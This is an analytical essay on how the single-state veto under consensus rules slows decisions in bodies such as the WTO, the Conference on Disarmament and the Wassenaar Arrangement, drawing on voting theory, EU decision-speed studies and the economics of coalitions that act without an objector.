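# The single-state veto in international technology governance, and the alternatives to one comprehensive treaty

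## What consensus means in international bodies, and why states keep it

Governments negotiate over weapons, trade and sensitive technology in standing international bodies. Many of these bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no state present formally objects. Any one member can therefore block a decision. Diplomats call that power a veto, although the word has an older and better-known meaning in the UN Security Council. Bodies that work by consensus include the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva; the World Trade Organization (WTO), in nearly all its business; the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls; and the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. Much of what reaches these bodies now concerns dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

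Members of international bodies often decide by consensus out of habit, even where the rules let them vote. Lockwood Payton (2010), in a paper for the European University Institute, noted that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, yet many take decisions without using them.

### The rule in the legal texts

The most cited definition of consensus is in a footnote to Article IX of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (WTO). The article commits members to keep deciding by consensus, as they had under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under the footnote, a body has reached consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A member that is absent or stays silent therefore does not prevent consensus, even if its ministers oppose the decision. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki examine the legal meaning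 of silence at length in *Silence in WTO*.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus more briefly, as "the absence of any formal objection" (Article 161(8)(e), in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*). This part of the Convention sets up a body to manage mining of the deep seabed. In the original 1982 text, the body's 36-member Council settles procedure by simple majority and most matters of substance by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. It needs consensus only for a few contentious items, including the mining regulations and the sharing of the proceeds. For these, the Council's president has 14 days to find out whether any member would object to a proposal and, if so, three more to convene a conciliation committee of up to nine members. The committee then has 14 days to find a text that everyone can accept, and if it fails it must report the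 grounds of the opposition. The objector keeps its veto, but its reasons must be reported within about a month, which the WTO footnote doesn't require.

Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every state must say yes, so a state can block a decision by staying silent. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) stress in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text and recording its reservations. The WTO agreement requires unanimity for changes to Article IX, which take effect only once all members have accepted them. Members can write notice periods or silence procedures into their ordinary rules of procedure, as the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains, but those rules cannot alter the Article IX footnote that defines consensus, so the veto is one of the hardest things in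 the organisation to remove.

Under majority voting, an objector can be outvoted. The WTO agreement also provides for voting. If members cannot reach consensus, they are to vote, with one vote each, unless the agreement provides otherwise. In practice, they almost never vote. Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*, contrasts the written rules with a practice in which a handful of the 166 members have repeatedly stopped decisions. The habit of avoiding votes predates the WTO. The GATT of 1947 mentioned only voting, as *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out, but by the 1960s its parties had stopped voting on everything except waivers and new members, according to the history by O'Hara that *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021) reviews.

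China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution by voting against it. None of the ten elected members can defeat one alone. Council resolutions are also the only UN resolutions that can be legally binding, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Under consensus, Malta has the same formal power as the United States. That power is slight in the General Assembly, where a state can end the consensus by requesting a vote, but the Assembly then votes on the proposal. In bodies that cannot fall back on a vote, one state's objection defeats the proposal.

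The presiding officer judges whether an objection exists. According to InforMEA, an information service on environmental treaties, the officer asks whether there is consensus and, hearing no formal objection, declares the matter decided. Some presiding officers have applied this rule loosely. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection. Jean Ripert had earlier declared the UN climate convention adopted while oil-exporting states and Malaysia were asking for the floor. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts both episodes and the problem they raise. If a chair may ignore some objections, someone must decide how many, and a fixed number amounts to a voting rule. Without a fixed number, a chair will probably find it easier to ignore an objection from Bolivia than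 one from Russia.

### Where an objection can fall

In a strict consensus body, a single objection can block almost any of the decisions needed to produce a final text. The first of these decisions is the agenda. The Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026) lists eight items, from nuclear disarmament to an arms race in outer space, but members must also agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate on any of them.

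A single state can also block the choice of a chair or other officers. The Conference on Disarmament avoids this by rotating its presidency among members, as UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament to Hold First Public Plenary of its 2026 Session* (2026) describes. The WTO has no similar safeguard for its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. The United States has blocked appointments for years, and no judges remain. Steptoe's *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision-Making* notes that the WTO agreement recognises voting as a fallback. However, a footnote leaves decisions on disputes to separate rules, which require consensus.

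States can also object to who may take part. On 16 November 2026, a dispute over observers' rights disrupted a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) identified Russia as the cause. The same conference ended without a negotiating mandate, the formal instruction that sets what a group may produce and by when. The convention's 128 parties will continue talks until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributed that result to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed it to both Russia and the United States. Accounts often differ in this way because a state that shares an objection need not voice it. Ebo and Prizeman describe delegations that "hide behind" the one that breaks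 consensus.

Removing contentious wording does not guarantee consensus. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet periodically to review it, and in 2026 the drafters of the final document cut nearly everything that might provoke an objection. They removed a passage on Iran's "non-compliance", every reference to North Korea, and a direct call for American and Russian talks on a successor to the New START treaty. The conference still did not adopt the document. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reported that this was the third failure in a row, after Russia blocked the 2022 text and the United States, among others, blocked the 2015 one. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay, but no review conference has ever adopted a decision that way, mostly because the parties think a document without consensus would carry little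 political weight.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The longest block has been on the Conference on Disarmament's programme of work. The Conference is the world's only standing forum where states from all regions negotiate disarmament treaties, and its 65 members include every state with nuclear weapons, as The Express Tribune (2026) noted. The last treaty it negotiated was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the Conference itself could not adopt because India would not accept the text. Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote with India against. Russia accepted this move on the ground that the situation was exceptional, and Australia assured the Assembly that it should set no precedent.

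Members have negotiated no treaty since. They had rival priorities: a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium in bombs), a convention abolishing nuclear weapons, or legal guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. From the late 1990s China wanted talks on weapons in outer space alongside any talks on fissile material, and the United States refused. Pakistan later became the main objector, arguing that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stocks. By mid-2013 it had blocked every draft programme of work since 2009, according to *No action on CD/1952*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings.

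Objections that summer came from more than one side. In June 2013 Iran's ambassador, then president of the Conference, offered a draft without the usual reference to a fissile-material treaty. Pakistan was ready to support it, but other delegations acknowledged that it had no consensus. In August the next president, from Iraq, restored the reference. Fihn (2013) reported in *CD fails again* that this version had no consensus either and that the president never submitted it for adoption.

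Nine years later, members agreed on a decision about their work for 2022, in which they acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. The decision is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). In August 2026 Pakistan itself took over the presidency. According to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, warned against blaming the machinery, since the same body had produced landmark treaties under essentially the same rules. He compared it to a bus, which is not at fault if its passengers cannot agree where to go. The 2026 session was due to end on 11 September, so no negotiation can begin before 2027.

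Andrabi has a stake in that argument, but it is partly right. The disagreement is real, and no voting rule would make Pakistan stop producing fissile material. But the consensus rule does prevent the states that want a treaty from starting to write one in the only forum where all the nuclear powers sit.

### Why states keep the rule

States keep consensus despite this record partly for legal reasons. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and defenders of consensus extend that principle to the negotiations. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, endorsed a statement rejecting this extension on the grounds that a state exercises its sovereignty by deciding whether to join an agreement, and has no right to prevent others from having one. This argument is hard to answer for a treaty conference, since a state that dislikes the text can stay out. It has less force inside an organisation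 whose members can be outvoted. Three-quarters of WTO members could in law adopt an interpretation of the trade rules that a minority rejects. The same majority could decide that a member refusing certain amendments may leave, or may stay only with the others' permission. The WTO's habit of deciding by consensus protects members from having such obligations imposed on them.

The strongest argument for consensus is that a vote can produce a treaty without bringing in the states whose compliance matters. In 2017, states tired of the stalemate negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under rules that allowed voting, and adopted it by 122 votes to one with one abstention. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part. France objected that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons, and so far it has been right, since no nuclear power has joined. The test-ban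 treaty adopted by vote in 1996 is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and India, which had objected to it, is among those that have not ratified. States that voted for the 2017 treaty would reply that a common standard puts pressure on states outside it, though this effect is slower and harder to measure.

Consensus benefits small states because negotiators must deal with a government's objection before they can finish, even if it has only one vote among nearly 200 and little money or military power. But large states were the ones that promoted the rule. Decolonisation left the industrialised countries in the minority, and in the 1970s the more influential states favoured consensus at the Law of the Sea conference as a counterweight to the developing countries' votes. The rule protects all members equally in law, but in practice the protection depends on how much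 pressure a government can withstand. *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* describes how a few governments strike compromises in the "Green Room", the WTO's small informal meetings, and then press weaker members to accept them.

Supporters of consensus also expect states to comply better with rules they have agreed to. Reaching Critical Will (2009) gave this argument but doubted it, because it had seen many delegations join a consensus and read out their reservations. A later case supports the doubt by showing that a state may not object to a rule and still decline to follow it. In 2023 a UN working group adopted without a vote a voluntary framework on managing ammunition. Russia did not block it but distanced itself from the outcome, and in 2025 announced that it did not intend to comply.

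What states do when they can choose may be better evidence than any of these arguments. They often vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, whose resolutions are only recommendations. At its eightieth session, 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted went to a vote. When states must carry out the decisions themselves, they tend to return to consensus. The parties to the 2017 nuclear ban wrote voting into their rules, some of them expressly to escape the single-state veto, yet they have made every decision at their three meetings by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman suggest keeping the consensus requirement for outcomes that states must put into effect at home and relaxing it for procedure and political declarations. This proposal fits the evidence. A limit on what states possess achieves little unless the states that possess it take part, but letting one state block a discussion doesn't protect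 any state from an obligation.

### The strain from dual-use technology

These arguments developed around nuclear weapons, which few states can make and which governments own. Dual-use technology changes faster. A ban on nuclear test explosions covers the same act now as in 1996, but a control on computer chips has to specify a level of performance, and ordinary products may exceed that level before the members next meet. The members must then all agree on an update to keep the rule working, so one state can block changes to existing rules as well as the adoption of new ones.

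Private firms make most of these items and sell them to civilian customers. The delegates do not own what they are negotiating about, and may understand it less well than the companies do. Meanwhile, the technology spreads to more users, makers and countries. Each new country that produces it adds a government whose cooperation a later agreement will need, so waiting makes agreement harder to reach. In the same speech that defended the Conference's rules, Ambassador Andrabi warned that advances in outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence were outpacing the frameworks meant to govern them.

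Delay also helps some members at the expense of others. A state that is behind gains from every year in which it can still buy or copy what its rivals have, and a state that is ahead may want no limits at all. Fissile material, which fuels both reactors and bombs, is an early example, because production stayed lawful while talks on banning it failed to start. A government that benefits from delay can cause it by objecting, without having to win an argument, and the time it gains depends largely on how often the body meets.

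Governments unwilling to wait for consensus have turned to four kinds of substitute. Plurilateral agreements bind only the states that join them. Voluntary norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, without legal force. Advisory bodies of experts assess evidence for governments but cannot make rules. Multistakeholder platforms let companies, researchers or civil society write or apply rules with governments. A few treaties instead weaken the veto by letting their parties update some provisions by vote.

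## How one objection delays a decision, and what it costs to go ahead without the objector

When one state objects in a consensus body, the other members can wait for it to change its mind, offer it something in return for its agreement, weaken the proposal, or leave the forum and act on their own. Each option has drawbacks, but most research on them concerns legislatures and the European Union, so it applies only partly to bodies that deal with weapons and sensitive technology.

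### What an objector can demand

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) divided the cost of any voting rule into two parts. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions it opposes. They fall as the rule requires more members to agree and reach zero under unanimity, because a member will not consent to its own harm. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of members who must agree. If K of N members must agree, each can expect a total cost of C(K) + D(K), where C is external costs and D is decision costs. A rational member that does not yet know which proposals will come up would choose the K that minimizes this sum.

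Decision costs rise most steeply as the required share of votes nears unanimity. Under majority rule, a member that asks too much for its vote gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Unanimity removes that option, since the others need every member's consent. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to the rest of the group and would cost one reluctant member 5. Any payment between 5 and 100 leaves everyone better off than no agreement, so the reluctant member has reason to hide that it would accept 6. If two such members each hold out for 60, the agreement fails even though everyone could have gained from it. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards to go to "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". They thought decision costs in a large group might approach infinity if one counts the bargains that are never made.

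A small step away from unanimity removes much of this power. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a change to a plot's permitted use fails only if 20 per cent of neighbouring owners protest. Winning over 80 per cent of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them, largely because no single neighbour's consent is essential.

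The same theory explains why governments might still want a veto. Buchanan and Tullock expected a member to insist on near-unanimity, and to accept the delay, where a decision could do it severe damage. Arms control is plainly such a subject. But they also point out in *The Rule of Unanimity* that failing to act leaves in place any harm that joint action would have removed. When every state has a veto, each can block bad rules but must also do without good rules that others block.

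Objecting states tend to ask for a concession in some other dispute, and rarely for money, in return for their consent. Negotiators call this linkage. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) recounts that after 1979 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, threatened to obstruct the European Community's decisions until she got her "own money back" from its budget. SWP, a German research institute on foreign policy, complains that governments still use their vetoes in the European Union to push through particular interests. China's demand for talks on outer space alongside talks on fissile material was a milder case, since both subjects were on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament.

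Linkage can also break a deadlock. *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) describes how supporters of a proposal win over a reluctant government with side payments, or with a promise to give way on another issue, now or later. These package deals allow decisions that would otherwise fail, but they take time to negotiate.

If the supporters have nothing to offer, they can weaken the text. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of this problem in *Veto Players* (2002). He defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. In his theory, change becomes harder as the veto players' positions move further apart, but adding another veto player makes no difference if its position lies between those of the existing ones.

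Schulz and König use a simple model with seven governments whose preferred policies lie at points 1 to 7 on a line. Under unanimity, no existing policy between 1 and 7 can change, because any move takes it further from what some government wants. If five of the seven governments are enough to change a policy, only policies between 3 and 5 cannot change. Schulz and König call the range in which policies cannot change the gridlock interval.

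The model can also measure dilution. Higher numbers stand for stricter controls on a technology, and 0 is the starting point, with no controls. A government accepts a proposal if it is closer than 0 to the government's preferred point. The government at 1 will therefore accept anything below 2, and under unanimity no stricter text can pass, although the middle government wants 4. If five governments are enough, the one at 3 becomes decisive and the limit rises to 6. Adding an eighth government at 4 would leave the unanimity limit at 2, as Tsebelis's theory predicts, but adding one at 0.2 would lower it to 0.4.

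A diluted text is also hard to strengthen later. Once the seven governments have adopted a control at 1.9, the government at 1 will veto every increase, because the rule is already stricter than it would like. Under consensus, a weak text may well be final, even though diplomats often defend it as a first step.

The prospect of a veto can stop a proposal before anyone formally objects. A sponsor may decide not to spend months drafting, and a chair may withhold a text, as the Iraqi president of the Conference on Disarmament did in 2013. Counting formal objections therefore understates the effect of the consensus rule, and nobody has a good way of counting the proposals that governments abandoned early. The spread of consensus has probably made this harder. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations, found a widespread and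 abrupt increase in the use of consensus, and argued that it made decision-making more opaque. Without a recorded vote, an outsider may be unable to tell how many governments opposed a proposal.

### How long the wait lasts

Large consensus bodies might be slow to decide even if nearly every member agrees. If each of n members independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, all of them accept with probability 0.99ⁿ. If the body tries once a year, the average wait is 1/0.99ⁿ years, counting the year in which it succeeds. The values of n below are the membership sizes of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the WTO.

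| Members | Probability that all accept | Average wait | Average wait if the body may ignore one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.66 | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 128 | 0.28 | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 166 | 0.19 | 5.3 years | 2.0 years |

The last column supports Buchanan and Tullock's point about small departures from unanimity. In a body the size of the WTO, being allowed to ignore one objection cuts the average wait by more than half.

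But the calculation is a poor guide to real organisations. If the probability of acceptance falls slightly, to 0.95, the average wait is almost nine years for 42 members and about 5,000 years for 166. WTO members do sometimes agree, so the assumption of independence must be wrong. Governments consult their allies, negotiate in regional groups and respond to the same events, so when one accepts a proposal, others become more likely to accept it. This makes agreement more common than the formula implies.

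Objections also persist from one year to the next, and this makes the formula err in the other direction, by underestimating the wait. Two bodies might each adopt half of their proposals at the first attempt. In the first, every failed proposal has a fresh even chance the following year, so the average wait is two years. In the second, every failed proposal faces a government that will never accept it, so the average wait is infinite, even though the two bodies have identical records after one year. The Conference on Disarmament looks more like the second body. If Pakistan is certain to object to talks on fissile material, a proposal to start them will fail whether the other 64 members each agree with probability 0.9 or 1.

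A delay caused by one objection ends only if the objecting government changes its policy, receives something it values more, or the others go ahead without it. Knowing what the objector gains from delay helps predict whether any of these will happen, whereas the size of the membership does not.

### Evidence on voting rules and speed

The European Union is the best place to test these ideas because its treaties set different voting rules for different subjects, so researchers can compare how long proposals wait under each rule. The European Commission proposes a law, and the Council of national ministers then adopts it either unanimously or by qualified majority, a weighted vote that for decades required about five-sevenths of the total.

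Schulz and König examined 5,183 proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994, of which the Council had decided 3,708 by the end of 1995. They used survival analysis, which keeps unfinished cases in the sample. After allowing for policy area, type of law, year and the role of the European Parliament, they estimated that a proposal stayed pending more than 4.8 times as long if it needed unanimity. The Parliament's formal involvement had the next largest effect, lengthening the wait by 286 per cent. The median proposal took only 156 days, but one on exemptions from value-added tax took almost ten years (3,626 days).

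Golub studied 1,141 directives from 1974 to 1995. Directives are laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. Between 1974 and 1979, directives open to majority voting took 74 per cent less time than those that needed unanimity. Unanimity therefore took nearly four times as long, close to the later estimate. Many specialists had thought the written voting rule hardly mattered in the 1970s, because governments had informally agreed in 1966, at French insistence, to respect each other's vital interests. Golub concluded that ministers had been using majority voting all along.

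The advantage of majority voting then shrank. For directives proposed from 1979 on, the wait grew by 38 per cent under unanimity and by 362 per cent under majority voting, where it had been very short. This narrowed the gap between the two rules to 13 per cent. Golub called this the "Thatcher effect" and took it as evidence that one awkward government can slow even decisions on which it could be outvoted. That may be right, but the variable marks every proposal made since 1979, so it would also pick up the recession of the early 1980s or anything else that changed at about the same time.

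Governments probably keep unanimity for the subjects on which they most expect to disagree, such as tax, so some of the delay measured in these estimates would have occurred under any rule. Schulz and König control for broad policy areas, which helps, but the same area can include both easy and difficult proposals.

Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, tried to avoid this problem by studying a change in the rules. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, moved some subjects, but not others, from unanimity to majority voting. Häge compared 1,038 legislative proposals from before and after the change. For subjects that moved to majority voting, the median time to a first Council decision was 580 days before and 596 days after, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this group had only 90 proposals, and for most of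 them the treaty also gave the Parliament an equal say. In subjects where the Parliament gained that power, the median wait rose from 251 to 581 days. Majority voting may have saved time that the Parliament's new role then took up, but Häge concluded that the data could not separate the two effects. He suspected that earlier studies had overlooked the same problem. This criticism applies less to Golub's figure for the 1970s, because the Parliament then gave only non-binding opinions.

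Two later studies suggest that both the voting rule and the extent of disagreement affect how long a decision takes. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, estimated governments' positions from the manifestos of their ruling parties and matched them to 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999. Decisions were faster under majority voting and, in agriculture, trade and the internal market, when the most distant governments were closer together. Manifestos are, however, a rough guide to what ministers want from a particular law. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, judged four earlier studies of decision speed unreliable on methodological grounds, then fitted a new model and also found that decisions were faster under majority voting and slower when disagreement was extreme.

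The European data are also evidence against the simple probability model. Schulz and König found that a proposal's prospects depended on how long it had been waiting, which would not happen if its chance of success were the same each year. Majority voting gave a proposal a much better chance of adoption during its first 300 days, but after that the chances were about equal under both rules, probably because the easy proposals had already passed. Golub's earlier study found no measurable delay after Greece joined in 1981 or Spain and Portugal in 1986, although the model predicts that new members slow decisions. In Tsebelis's theory, new members cause delay only if their positions fall outside the existing range. These countries may have added few such positions, because they had to accept the Community's existing law before they could enter.

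Comparisons across 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011 show the same pattern, but the effect is smaller. The European Union (EU) makes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so it makes sense to compare each organisation's output with its own past average. Over the long run, output grew more where members had given up more of their vetoes. A rise from 0.12 to 0.37 on an index of majority voting, the range covering the middle half of the sample, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the index of long-run output. When the Lisbon Treaty raised the EU's voting score from 0.22 to 0.27, the EU's output index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions.

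In the short run, organisations that already voted a good deal produced more after extending voting, while those that worked mainly by consensus tended to produce less. The long-run effect is somewhat fragile, since it loses statistical significance if the analysis doesn't control for either fixed differences between organisations or events that affected all of them in the same year.

None of these figures measures the effect of a veto on a body like the Conference on Disarmament. Golub's data leave out foreign and security policy, which governments handled outside the normal procedure. The 30-organisation sample counts the output of the Security Council for the United Nations, and only five states have a veto there. Counting decisions also gives a routine renewal the same weight as a new arms treaty. The Council of the European Union adopted about three-quarters of the proposals in König's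 sample, but the Conference on Disarmament has produced no treaty since 1996, so no comparable rate can be estimated for it.

A European government that loses a vote must still apply the law, but a nuclear power can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes. The European evidence is good enough to show that a veto slows decisions among states that broadly want to agree, but we can learn much less from it about how voting would affect decisions among rivals.

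States that want to drop a veto usually need the consent of those who hold it. The European Union, for example, can move to majority voting only by unanimous decision (SWP, 2024). For states facing a determined objector, leaving the forum is often more realistic than changing its voting rule.

### Acting without the objector

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that a decision applies to the whole group, but a coalition's rules apply only to its members, so their effect depends on what other states do. Suppose the members agree to withhold a sensitive product that other states also supply. If members account for a share s of world supply and outsiders raise their own output by a fraction g, world supply falls by a fraction s − g(1 − s).

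If a coalition withholds 80 of every 100 units and outsiders respond by raising their output by half, from 20 units to 30, total supply falls by 70 per cent. If the coalition withholds only 40 units, the same response takes outsiders from 60 units to 90, and supply falls by 10 per cent. Leakage, the part of the restriction that outsiders undo, rises from one-eighth to three-quarters, so halving the coalition's share cuts its effect by six-sevenths.

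Critical mass is the share of supply a coalition needs for its rules to work without the rest. It depends on the coalition's goal and on how much outsiders can expand their output. If outsiders can raise output by half, a coalition with a third of supply can't reduce the total even by withholding all of its own, and one that wants to halve the total needs two-thirds. If outsiders can double their output, those thresholds rise to a half and three-quarters.

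The coalition's restriction weakens as outsiders produce more. If outsiders raise output by half every year, the 20 units they made at the start become 30, then 45, then 67.5, and by the fourth year about 101. The restriction of the 80 per cent coalition has then lost all its effect. The 40 per cent coalition reaches that point in the second year. Real producers seldom grow so smoothly, because they may lack machines, skilled workers or a design that performs as well. In those cases, this calculation overstates the leakage. A coalition must also keep its rules up to date. Nelson (2022), in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, gives the example of 3D printers that escape control until states add them to a list.

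A restriction aimed at one buyer can fail even if the coalition is large. Suppose the target normally buys 10 of the world's 100 units, and the coalition, which makes 80, stops selling to it. Suppliers outside the coalition can send the target half of their 20 units without producing any more, while their former customers buy from the coalition instead. The target still gets its 10 units. A control on a single country therefore needs nearly all suppliers to take part, unless the outsiders' product is clearly worse or the coalition can persuade them not to sell.

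Outsiders also profit from the coalition's restraint, which tempts members to leave. Suppose the 80 per cent coalition consists of eight states with 10 units each. If one leaves, the outsiders' original 20 units become 30, which they raise by half to 45, so supply falls by 55 per cent instead of 70. The state that left now sells 15 units instead of none and still enjoys most of whatever security the restriction provides, while the other seven give up their sales. All eight members face the same temptation to free-ride, so the coalition may break up even though each of them would prefer it to survive.

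Coalitions can attract members by reserving benefits for them, such as research, sensitive components or market access. They can also refuse to trade with outsiders, but this works only if access to the members' market is worth more to an outsider than the extra sales it would lose by joining. A small coalition that threatens large producers may drive them to trade with each other instead.

States can also make their promises conditional on enough others joining. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, under which some WTO members cut tariffs on computers and similar goods, was to take effect only once governments covering about 90 per cent of world trade in those goods had joined. The participants extended the lower tariffs to all WTO members, so the remaining countries benefited without cutting their own, but their share of trade was small enough for the participants to accept this.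 Such a threshold protects the first states to join from having to act alone, but it also gives some bargaining power back to any large state needed to reach it. The test-ban treaty is the extreme case, since any one of the 44 states that must ratify it can keep it out of force.

Some agreements work without a critical mass of members. If states adopt a common format for electronic customs forms, those that use it save time whether or not others join, and each new member adds to the benefit. An objector can stay out without doing much harm, and may later want to join. But when an agreement limits a weapon or a dangerous material, a state that stays out gains an advantage over those that accept the limits. Coalitions are therefore a much better substitute for consensus when members benefit regardless of who else joins than when staying out gives a state an advantage.

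### Many agreements instead of one

If states keep forming coalitions, they end up with overlapping sets of rules that differ in membership and content. International lawyers call this fragmentation, and export control lists that differ from country to country are a familiar example. Scholars disagree about whether fragmentation is a reasonable response to deadlock or a way for strong states to get what they want.

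Robert Keohane and David Victor made the best-known case for several narrower agreements over one comprehensive treaty in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They used "regime complex" to mean a loosely connected set of agreements and institutions with no single one in charge. They argued that governments had failed to build one comprehensive climate system because their interests differed too much and they were too uncertain about what others would do. Under those conditions, a regime complex could adapt more easily than one treaty, because states could act on a problem they agreed about without settling the rest, and could change one arrangement without reopening the others. Keohane and Victor proposed judging a regime complex by standards such as coherence, accountability and fairness, and warned that a badly designed one could leave rules in conflict.

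*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, argues that powerful states benefit from fragmentation and often promote it. They can divide a subject into narrow agreements, negotiate them at one-off meetings and avoid creating courts or secretariats that might act independently. If weaker states gain influence in one forum, powerful states can move to another. Fragmentation deprives weaker states of the chance to trade support across issues, which is how many small countries can act together against a few large ones. It also makes responsibility hard to trace, because no single government appears to have designed the result.

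On this account, linkage lets one government hold up an unrelated decision, but it also lets a poor country obtain something in return for its consent. A narrow agreement among willing states removes both possibilities. There is some evidence that states see the veto as protection against unequal power. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties were more likely to include veto rights or exit clauses where the founders differed more in power. The two also tended to substitute for each other, so an organisation whose members had a veto was less likely to give them a formal right to leave.

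But weaker states change forums too, as states without nuclear weapons did to write the 2017 treaty banning them. Benvenisti and Downs can reply that the move changed little, because those states had no nuclear weapons to give up.

Their argument is therefore most persuasive where a coalition's members control something that others need. A group of advanced suppliers can decide what a country without its own industry may buy, and that country has no vote or veto in the group. Keohane and Victor's case is stronger where outsiders can ignore the new rules at little cost, or can join on the same terms as the founders. Which argument is stronger then depends largely on whether a coalition admits any state willing to meet its conditions, and on who may change those conditions later.

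## Export controls on chips and quantum technology in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep common control lists of items that firms may export only with a government licence. One list covers weapons and the other covers dual-use goods, software and technology. The group began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a committee through which Western states had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members include Russia and Ukraine as well as the United States, India and 26 of the 27 EU states. They try to prevent build-ups of arms that could destabilise a region and do not aim their controls at a particular country, as Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*.

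China is not a member. It applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

### How an item reaches the list

A new control starts with a proposal from one government. The proposal has to describe the item precisely enough for exporters and customs officers to recognise it, which for advanced technology usually means giving a number, such as a laser's output power. An experts group then works on the wording. The plenary of all members normally meets once a year in Vienna, usually in December, and decides by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Wassenaar commitments are political and not legally binding, so a new entry doesn't apply to exporters until their government has written it into law. The EU does this for all its member states at once by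 updating an annex to its export control regulation.

*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that adding a technology to the control lists can take up to three years. It attributes the delay to the need for all 42 members to agree and to the plenary meeting only once a year, in December. A proposal that just misses agreement has to wait another twelve months.

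A listing also leaves the final decision to the government, which must examine an export but may still approve it. In 2018 the Dutch company ASML received an order from China's largest chipmaker for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machine was already on the Wassenaar list, but the United States reportedly still had to campaign to stop the Netherlands from granting a licence, as The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) recounts.

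### What Russia blocked and what still passed

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Wassenaar members stopped supplying it with military and dual-use goods, but Russia stayed in the group. The group had no rule for expelling it, and CSIS points out that expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

In 2023 Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. The Netherlands planned to propose controls on equipment for making advanced chips, based on national controls announced that March, but its trade minister thought consensus was unlikely and that Russia might object. According to SIPRI, the Arrangement's members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) within the group, but governments later imposed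 controls on all three outside it. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia also used its veto to keep Montenegro from becoming a member.

The members did agree on other changes. At the end of 2023 they adopted new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components and clarified entries on sonar, encryption and rocket propulsion. Two years later they raised the energy density above which a rechargeable battery cell needs a licence, revised the power limits for lasers and clarified the entry on acoustic equipment for surveying the seabed, according to the *Implementation Progress Report 2025* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) adds that the members removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had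 military significance.

Most of the 2025 changes tidied the lists or relaxed them. A higher threshold for batteries, for example, removes controls on ordinary cells that have improved enough to exceed the old one. The quantum and chip proposals would have controlled new classes of product in fields where the United States and its allies are trying to keep a lead. Russia did not object to every addition, as the new controls of 2023 show, but the group keeps its discussions confidential, so outsiders can only guess why Russia let some through. Members have also agreed on chairs for the plenary, including Italy, Japan and South Korea, although all three have imposed sanctions on Russia.

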